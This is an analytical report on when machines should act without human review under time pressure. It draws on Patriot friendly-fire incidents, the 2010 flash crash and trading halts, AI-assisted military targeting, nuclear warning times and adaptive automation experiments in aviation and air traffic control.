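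The exemption removes only one layer of review. The developers must still test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must clearly show operators which actions they will take and which the machine will take. Operators need clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off, and officials must monitor whether later changes require new tests. The directive makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not itself set a maximum error rate.

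The June 2026 presidential memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating these rules, and CSIS reports that it also requires annual reviews after that. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the Pentagon's update as pending. The 2023 text remains in force unless the Pentagon has since replaced it.

Soon after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego asked what would protect them if the rewrite sped up deployment, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The exemption shows why these changes should be considered separately. Removing a meeting of senior officials may do little harm if the testing is sound, but shortening the tests removes evidence needed to justify giving the machine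 authority.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system that can engage targets automatically. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the system appears to have shot down nine ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar.

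The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three. It found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. SpaceNews's summary of the report says Patriot had been given too much autonomy. The board also blamed equipment that was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

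The same machine, with the same rate of mistakes per flight, might warrant automatic authority in one war and not in another, depending on how many missiles the enemy fires. Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, though not every aircraft flew near a Patriot. But two of the 11 objects they shot down, or 18%, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had intercepted them all while making the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of the objects shot down would have been friendly.

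The missiles came in small numbers, so crews had options between firing at everything and never firing. They could often have taken longer over an uncertain target or asked another unit what it saw, but the automatic procedure always operated as if a saturation attack were under way.

Patriot crews could already override the system, but this did not save the aircraft. Britain's defence ministry found in its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little on spotting false alarms. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, quotes the head of the Army's air-defence branch complaining of an "unwarranted trust in automation". This weakens the directive's exemption, which depends on supervision by an operator, because operators who have been trained to believe the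 display add little protection even though they meet the formal condition.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's follow-up work, blames the institution more than the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors, a role that takes more expertise, but that the Army kept training them in routine drills. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also uses Patriot as an example of automation bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures. The identification problem was also old. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board, which found the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

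More human control would not have fully solved the problem. The captain of the Vincennes made his own decision, with his crew's advice, and killed 290 people. The board's recommendation is convincing for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, but a crew facing dozens of missiles at once would probably have to return to the automatic procedure.

### What the successful systems have in common

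The fighter, braking and nuclear systems each respond to a narrowly defined condition, such as too little room to clear a hill or pressure above a fixed limit. Patriot had to classify flying objects as friends, enemies or types of missile, which made errors more likely and made its accuracy depend on what was in the air at the time.

These systems also take a single, limited action. Pulling up, braking or cooling a reactor can be the wrong choice, but the harms it could cause are fairly easy to list in advance. Autoland does more, since it has to choose an airport and fly there, but its makers could still test the whole sequence. Firing a missile is also a single action, but nobody can reverse it.

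In each case, the alternative is clearly worse than a false alarm. Let q be the chance that an emergency is real when the machine acts, M the harm from failing to act in a real emergency, and F the harm from acting needlessly. If acting in time prevents the harm, acting is better than doing nothing when:

q > F/(F + M)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the machine should act whenever the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%. If a missed emergency is only four times as bad as a needless action, the machine should act only when the chance of an emergency is above 20%. When the difference in harm is large, a machine is useful even if its judgment is quite poor. But these thresholds assume that the only alternative is to do nothing. If a person has time to look again, the machine has to do better than that person would.

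Finally, engineers had tested these systems and knew roughly how often they failed. Testing alone is not enough, because Patriot had also been tested extensively. The tests have to include the conditions in which the machine will have authority, which for Patriot turned out to be long periods with few missiles and crowded, mostly friendly skies.

### Can a general-purpose aid earn the same authority?

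A *learned* aid gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas the older systems follow rules that engineers wrote. A *general-purpose* aid, such as a large language model, can also attempt almost any task described in words. Both properties make it harder to predict what the aid will do in conditions its developers did not test.

Automatic braking shows that a learned component can safely have some authority. Many cars use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, but the system activates only in a narrow set of situations and can only brake. It still works less well in some conditions than in others. Cicchino found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian detection hit 27% fewer pedestrians overall, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting. In 2025, Cicchino's institute tested three cars with a dummy pedestrian at night, and two of them often failed to stop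 when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a roadworker's jacket.

A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, and an engineer who knew only the average success rate would not have predicted it. The harm is limited here because the driver is still supposed to be watching, and a car that fails to brake is no worse than one without the system, but the same error could have killed someone if the car had been driving itself.

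With a general-purpose aid, testing takes much longer to give the same assurance. To show with 95% confidence that an aid makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases with no serious errors. These cases must resemble those in which the aid will act alone, which are hurried and often unusual, so there may be few to test on. If the developer updates the model, the testers cannot assume the old result still holds.

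The machine's authority is also easy to widen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons could already select and attack targets alone, and that only policy and procedure keep an operator in charge of them. It also gives an example of how the conditions for an attack could widen without anyone deciding to widen them. A commander approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. Software agents raise a similar problem when someone approves a plan and the situation changes before the agent has carried it out.

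*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity in AI weapons are design problems that operators cannot fix once a system is in use. It therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's record supports the claim about design, since neither the crews' vigilance nor their ability to override the system made up for poor identification equipment. But it also shows that certification at the start is not enough, because a system certified for one kind of war may be used in another.

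Not all suppliers of general-purpose models want them to have this authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against it. The dispute is evidence of how seriously the two sides disagree, but not of how often the models would make mistakes.

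A friendly-fire incident from the same period may have been a person's mistake, made during a surge of attacks, rather than a failure of automation. On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the US military command's first statement, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles while responding to the drones.

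The best argument for giving learned aids more authority is that they should be compared with the hurried person who would otherwise decide. An aid that errs more often than its developers would like could still do better than a fighter pilot who has only seconds to identify an aircraft. Fixed rules also fail outside the conditions their designers imagined. Auto GCAS cannot avoid a hill that is missing from its map, but a more general system might detect it.

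The evidence for that comparison is still thin. The systems behind Autoland's first landing, the F-16 pilots' survival and the fall in rear-end crashes each had one narrow job. These cases show that machine authority can save lives, but we cannot infer from them how a language model would behave if a hospital or a military headquarters let it act alone whenever its staff fell behind. The nearest favourable case is the software company that let many AI-reviewed code changes through without human review, but its developers could undo most mistakes.

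*Runtime assurance* lets engineers use a capable but unpredictable system without trusting it completely. A simple monitor, which they can test thoroughly, checks a complex controller and switches to a safe manoeuvre when a limit is near. Auto GCAS already does this for human pilots, and it would work much the same way if a neural network were flying. The network could operate freely within the limits, but the monitor would have final authority.

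This depends on measuring how close the danger is. Height above the ground is easy to measure, but no instrument shows how close a triage recommendation is to killing someone. A hospital could instead limit what the aid may do when nurses are overloaded, for example by letting it move patients up the queue but never down. If a nurse needs four minutes per patient and the aid wrongly moves someone ahead of five others, those five each wait four minutes longer. That delay does far less harm than wrongly telling a patient with a heart attack to wait, but the hospital would need to cap such moves so that the aid could not mark everyone as urgent.

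The aid's extra authority also needs a defined end. Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, and a nuclear safety system gives operators a known period to prepare, but a surge may have no obvious end, and its backlog can last for hours after arrivals return to normal. An organisation that lets an aid act alone during a surge should decide beforehand which measurement will end that permission and who will check the decisions the aid made in the meantime.

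## Slowing the decision or withholding machine action

When an organisation cannot rely on hurried checks or accept the mistakes they let through, it may prefer to delay an action until someone has had time to review it, or to keep the machine from acting at all. The best-documented examples come from financial exchanges, where computers place most of the orders and the exchange can stop them all at once.

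### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment fund's program began selling E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint report by the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who usually hold contracts only for moments, bought some of these contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

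Too few investors wanted to buy contracts and keep them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. According to the SEC, the Dow Jones share index was 3.9% below the previous day's close at 2:42 and 9.16% below it five minutes later. The drop was still too small to trigger a market-wide trading halt under the rules then in force.

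At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to keep each fall in price from setting off more automatic sell orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the large seller stopping.

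The regulators' report, as quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), concludes that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and give algorithms time to reset. CME Group (2010) also credits the pause with the recovery, though it has an interest in praising its own safeguard. No one can know what would have happened without the pause, and such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the E-mini reached its low for the day just as the pause began, which makes coincidence less likely.

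Five seconds is hardly enough time for a fund manager to find out why prices are falling, so computers probably did much of the reassessing, following rules that people had written beforehand. The pause helped by interrupting the machines' reactions to one another, which is a different benefit from giving a person time to check.

It did not protect individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time. Some shares traded for a penny, because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that the New York Stock Exchange had made matters worse by slowing trading when other exchanges did not. Orders could go to places with fewer buyers.

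### Do halts calm trading or bring it forward?

After the crash, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records that the current version began as a trial and became permanent in 2019. Trading in a share can stop for five minutes if its price leaves a band, typically 5% either side of its average over the previous five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading.

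These market-wide halts, or *circuit breakers*, have a mixed record. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe earlier halts in America and China. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group*, which the MWCB Working Group (2021) of exchanges and industry advisers wrote, covers four in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Four examples show how differently a market can behave after one:

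| Halt | Trigger | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | Dow down 350 points | 30 minutes | Prices hit the next limit 24 minutes after reopening, and the market closed early |
| China, 4 January 2016 | Main index down 5% | 15 minutes | The index hit the 7% limit within 7 minutes, and the market closed |
| US, 9 March 2020 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes | Prices rose at first, then ended the day down 7.6% |
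| US, 18 March 2020 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes | Prices fell further, then ended the day down 5.2% |

China's rule lasted four days. On 7 January 2016, the market hit both limits again, the whole trading session lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule by that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility.

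One explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which a coming halt draws prices towards the threshold. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, because they won't be able to sell during it. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this behaviour and compared it with E-mini trading. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that price swings in the data from 2013 to 2020 grew at an increasing rate as the market approached a threshold.

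Researchers disagree about whether this happened in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts. The four halts are too few to settle the question, and all came within ten days, during a pandemic and emergency action by central banks.

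Pauses in single shares are much more common, but they are still hard to study. They happen when prices are already moving violently, so a simple comparison will make them look harmful. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoid this problem by studying Tokyo, where the exchange sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. One share may pause after a move of 1.5% and another only after 3%, largely because of where their prices fall in the exchange's table. Kasahara and Yamada use these differences to estimate that a pause reduced volatility over the next half-hour by about 31%.

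They also found that the pauses helped because traders used them to place new orders against the direction of the price move. By the time trading began, about 14% of the initial move had reversed. Most of these pauses came at the morning opening and lasted about three minutes, so they differ from a halt in the middle of a crash. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses improved pricing while they lasted but increased volatility afterwards.

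On balance, brief pauses seem to help when someone can use the time to supply what is missing, in this case orders on the other side. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because people change their behaviour when they expect it to be reached. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. A software company could create a similar rush by announcing that it will stop accepting unreviewed changes at five o'clock.

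### Pace set by events and pace set by choice

A ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile, but the software company that ordered its developers to double their output chose its own pace. An organisation can distinguish these situations by asking what it would lose if nobody acted for an hour. The ship might lose its crew, while the company would finish a feature an hour later.

Markets fall between these cases. Traders may feel forced to keep up because anyone who slows down alone may lose money to faster rivals, but most would lose little if everyone slowed together. An exchange can make everyone slow down by halting trading, but the halt has to cover related markets too. In March 2020, CME's staff stopped related futures by hand after hearing about each stock-market halt on a conference call, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays over the four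 halts.

In war, no one can pause both sides the way an exchange can halt trading, so commanders often treat speed as something the enemy forces on them. Sometimes the enemy does, but an army that attacks first chooses when to begin and usually chooses how many targets to attack that day.

### AI-supported targeting

AI has greatly increased the number of possible targets that staff can find. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets in Gaza in a day, while staff had previously produced about 50 a year. Emelia Probasco of the research centre CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps using the Maven system had matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If the same 20 people divided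 these decisions among themselves, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each.

Review times are much harder to establish. War on the Rocks (2026) cites contested reporting that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing proposals from Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. In that 2024 reporting, *+972 Magazine* quoted intelligence officers who described checks of about 20 seconds, a list of up to 37,000 people and an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

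If the officers' figures are right, reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per entry would take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per entry, it would take about 12,300 hours, or 25 days for 50 reviewers working ten hours a day. That commitment is large but possible, so at least part of the hurry would have been a choice about staff and pace.

Speed can also be a problem when a system detects something correctly. In 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader in Barisha, Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the survivor said he and his two friends who died were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting the vehicle did not establish who was in it, and with troops 300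 metres away the commander may have felt there was no time to find out.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school and its grounds in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites Bloomberg's finding that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

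Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. That would be compatible with everything Bloomberg reported, since a person can approve a recommendation without discovering that the evidence behind it is old. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's report that an intelligence review of the strike had been delayed. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so the public does not know how long anyone examined the target.

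A school does not move, however. The attackers may have needed to hit many places at once to achieve surprise, but they could have checked the building before that morning. Recent images could have shown planners what it was in time to remove it from the list, while more time with the old images would have helped much less.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI verification could work well if the second system uses newer or independent information. If it reads the same outdated records, it will probably repeat the error and make people more confident in it.

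Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes because governments rarely say which strikes involved AI. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* identifies a student killed in Iraq in 2024 as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so AI may not have caused the increase. The findings still count against claims that AI was already making strikes safer.

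### What an approval in seconds is worth

The military case for speed is strongest when a target is about to move or fire. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could launch a Scud missile and drive away within minutes. An Air Force survey of the war found that patrolling aircrews saw launches on 42 occasions but located the launcher well enough to attack on only eight. Each launcher that escaped could fire again at a city or a base. Soldiers under attack also remain in danger while their commanders confirm where the fire is coming from.

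Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that approval is only the last step, after analysts have verified the intelligence and lawyers have reviewed the proposed strike. If others have spent hours on a target, a commander who approves it in 20 seconds may be acting responsibly. The objection applies when the earlier steps have become just as quick, or when each reviewer assumes another has done the checking.

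The cost of waiting can be compared with its benefit. Let e be the chance that a proposed strike is wrong, V the value of a correct strike, and L the harm from a wrong one. A check stops a share c of wrong strikes, and s is the chance that the target is still there afterwards. If the check never stops a correct strike, waiting is better when:

e·L·[1 − s(1 − c)] > (1 − s)(1 − e)·V

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the value lost when correct targets escape. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong and a ten-minute check catches 60% of those. For a building, s is 1, so nothing escapes and the check is always worthwhile. For a launcher that stays put for an average of ten minutes and may leave at any moment, s is about 0.37. The check is then worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If that ratio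 is above 9, never striking is better than striking unchecked.

A commander could not use this calculation as a legal test. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) criticises the habit of turning complex legal and ethical judgments into numerical thresholds, and says AI may inform such judgments but should never replace them. The calculation still shows why one time limit for all targets makes little sense.

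The humanitarian argument begins with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If there is doubt about whether a school or home is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not, which amounts to a legal safe default. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. The word "feasible" leaves room for real emergencies, but it is hard to see why it should excuse an army that has given itself more targets than it can verify.

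Someone with only a few seconds to decide can notice an obvious mistake, but cannot ask where the intelligence came from, how old it is or who else is in the building. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, discusses commanders who may have only seconds to authorise an attack, and notes that American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not itself set a time for that judgment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

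Longer reviews would not fix a display that hides the alternatives. If a system shows only its best target, the commander can approve or reject it but may never learn that another explanation fits the same evidence. A War on the Rocks article therefore recommends that military doctrine specify when systems must show competing explanations, other targets or uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. That would be a good use of extra time for fixed targets, but a crew with a missile seconds away would not have time to read the added information.

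### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. Once officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. If the warning is false, a launch could kill millions of people and start a nuclear war.

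On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later recalled being only about half sure. He explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Petrov's superiors would have decided what to do next, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

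Governments have since made political commitments to keep people in control. The United States, Britain and France did so in a 2022 joint statement, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments do not guarantee the person deciding enough time to judge a warning, or prevent AI from shaping the warning's content.

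Submarines can provide that time. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can retaliate hours or days later, so its leaders need not launch on a warning that might be false. If the warning were true, they might still lose their land-based missiles and their own lives by waiting. The deadline for a decision therefore depends partly on which weapons a country builds and how it plans to use them, as well as on how fast missiles arrive.

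### When slowing works

Slowing is most useful when a safe default exists, everyone who could exploit the delay has to slow down too, and waiting does little harm compared with a mistake. A brief trading pause often meets all three conditions. So does a check on a fixed target weeks before a planned attack, provided the enemy does not learn of it.

A delay can be worthwhile even when it is harmful. In the most common kind of stroke, a clot blocks blood to part of the brain, and the neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large one destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. A drug can dissolve the clot, but it can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding instead. Doctors therefore scan the brain first, and hospitals try to make this faster. If the scan adds 20 minutes, the patient loses about 38 million neurons, or 3% of the 1.2 billion that Saver estimated such a stroke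 destroys without treatment.

An opponent can exploit a delay. If an air-defence system holds fire whenever its assessment is uncertain, an attacker may send cheap decoys to create uncertainty before sending the real missiles. Automatic missile defence exists partly because holding fire is not a safe default in that situation. If the machine withholds action, the defence depends on the people who must act instead, and they may not have time either.

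Doing nothing can also become more harmful the longer it lasts. Suppose a bank freezes every payment its AI flags as suspicious until a person reviews it. If 150 such payments arrive each day and reviewers can clear 100, the bank will have 500 frozen payments after ten days, and the next customer will wait five days for a review. Most customers would hardly be affected by an hour's delay, but a five-day delay may cause someone to miss their rent. The bank would need more reviewers, or a rule that releases small payments after a day, since refunding an occasional fraud may do less harm than delaying everyone else's payments.

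## Changing who does what as the load rises

An organisation can give a machine more authority, or make everyone slow down, for only part of the day. *Adaptive automation* changes the division of work between person and machine during operation. An aid might only show information on a quiet morning, recommend actions by noon and carry out routine ones during the evening rush. People would then keep practising during quiet periods and still get help when time is short.

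### What sets off a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes systems that shift tasks between person and machine when a critical event occurs, when the person's performance drops, or when physiological signs suggest overload. The person can also ask for help.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
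| An event | A threat appears and switches on all of an aircraft's defences | Designers must foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how well the person is coping |
| Measured performance | An operator misses changes on a map | The person has to do badly first |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate or brain activity suggests strain | The signs are indirect, and sensors fail |
| A person's request | A planner calls on the automation | Asking takes attention when there is least to spare |

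Designers often want to change who does what when "workload is too high", but *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that this condition is hard to make concrete. A fast heartbeat may be caused by overload, fear or physical exertion, and the same twenty radar contacts may overwhelm one officer and bore another.

Either the system or the person may make the switch. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* examines a third arrangement, in which each can suggest a change for the other to approve. Rouse's point about scarce attention is a reason to let the system decide, but people can ask for help under pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had planners match missiles to missions and tightened the time requirements towards the end. The planners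 then called on the automation significantly more often, without a significant change in how they solved the problem. The experiment does not show whether they asked for help at the best moments.

### Experiments on shared control

In their main experiment, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser used participants' measured performance to decide when a computer should take over a task. Participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on missions of about five minutes. They had 6 seconds to identify each target the drone found. They also had to steer the robot past obstacles, answer radio messages and notice when icons moved on a map. Sometimes they did everything by hand, and sometimes a computer identified the drone's targets throughout. In the adaptive version, the computer identified targets only if the participant was noticing too few of the moving icons.

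With either kind of automation, people noticed more of the moving icons, understood the situation better and reported less workload than they did by hand. They noticed more changes and reported less workload with adaptive automation than with constant automation.

The advantage might come from the change itself, which could refocus a tired person's attention. A later drone simulation tested this by changing the level of automation according to performance in one group and elapsed time in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. If that result holds up, changing the level on a fixed schedule may give much of the benefit of changing it in response to performance.

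Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, automated part of a control task on a timetable. The computer worked at a low, intermediate or high level of automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, while participants also monitored a second display. Performance on the control task depended mostly on the level of automation and was best at the low level. Monitoring of the second display depended more on duration and improved when the computer helped for longer. But combining the best level with the best duration did not give the best overall result, so designers cannot choose the two separately.

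A fault that will soon become dangerous is a harder case, because the computer may have to act without waiting for permission. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied such faults in 2000 with a simulated heating plant whose pipes could leak. People's acceptance of this kind of system depends partly on trust, which the same researchers had analysed in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999). When people could not stop the automation's safety actions, trust held steady only if the automation was completely reliable, and tended to fall if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Trust also fell when a person disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. A machine that steps in correctly during an emergency may therefore still lose its operator's trust, unless the operator can see why it acted.

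Newer results look better than they are. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had people fly a simulated fighter with no help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended taking over.

| | No help | Autopilot on request | AI recommends a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
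| Reported workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Everyone flew the three versions in that order, twice, on essentially the same mission. The AI version came two flights later on average than the version without help, so practice could have produced some of the gain. Most of the averages are exact multiples of one eighth, as they would be if four people flew each version twice, making eight flights per version.

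### An assistant for air traffic controllers

One detailed design comes from CODA, a European research project. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it offers to take over a routine task and waits for the controller to agree. In the third, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

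The controller always keeps aircraft apart, resolves conflicts and handles emergencies, whatever the load. CODA may help with a routine change of an aircraft's transponder code or suggest a speed that smooths the flow of traffic. But if the same change of speed would keep two aircraft apart, it is the controller's job.

CODA rates traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's mental strain as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and a short time ahead. Each rating then becomes a weighted score:

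score = (weight on now × current level) + (weight on later × predicted level)

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, traffic that is low now but will soon be high scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold for each mode, so it can start helping before the peak arrives.

With a single threshold, the mode could switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the assistant offered help at a score of 2 or more and stopped below that. As aircraft entered and left the sector, the score might alternate between 1.5 and 2, and the mode would change each time. CODA therefore uses a lower threshold for stepping down than for stepping up. If it stepped down only at a score of 1, the assistant in this example would keep offering help when the score fell to 1.5. CODA also requires the score to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes.

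The rules still have gaps. Veyrié and colleagues intend strain to raise the level of help only when traffic or task load is also high. But CODA uses the highest of the three scores, so severe strain alone could trigger the strongest mode when there is almost no traffic. A failed sensor is more worrying. If the estimate of strain becomes unavailable or unreliable, CODA leaves the strongest mode without waiting for traffic to ease. This limits the machine's authority as a precaution, but if a sensor came loose at peak traffic, an overloaded controller would have more tasks to approve.

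The paper specifies a design and does not measure whether controllers do better with it.

### When control comes back

Every change of mode gives the person something new to keep track of. The pilot at Nagoya fought an autopilot that was still following a command to abandon the landing. An aid that changes modes by itself creates more chances for such confusion. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes partly because more would be harder for controllers to remember. Their display also shows who is responsible for each task.

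Automation also tends to hand work back when the work is especially hard, because the conditions it can't handle are often difficult for people too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

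A person who takes over has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. If that takes 20 seconds and the machine disengages with 10 seconds left, the ratio of time required to time available is 2 before the person has started on the problem. A planned return of control can avoid this by coming early or in a lull. In a surge, its timing should also depend on the length of the queue, because an aid that withdrew as soon as fewer patients came in would leave the triage nurse with the longest queue of the day.

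### Authority agreed beforehand

An organisation can decide before a surge what the aid may do. A clear example is an aircraft that switches on its defences when a threat appears, so the crew have nothing to negotiate. The rule has to be more careful than "automate whenever possible", which *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns may harm people's overall capacity to respond.

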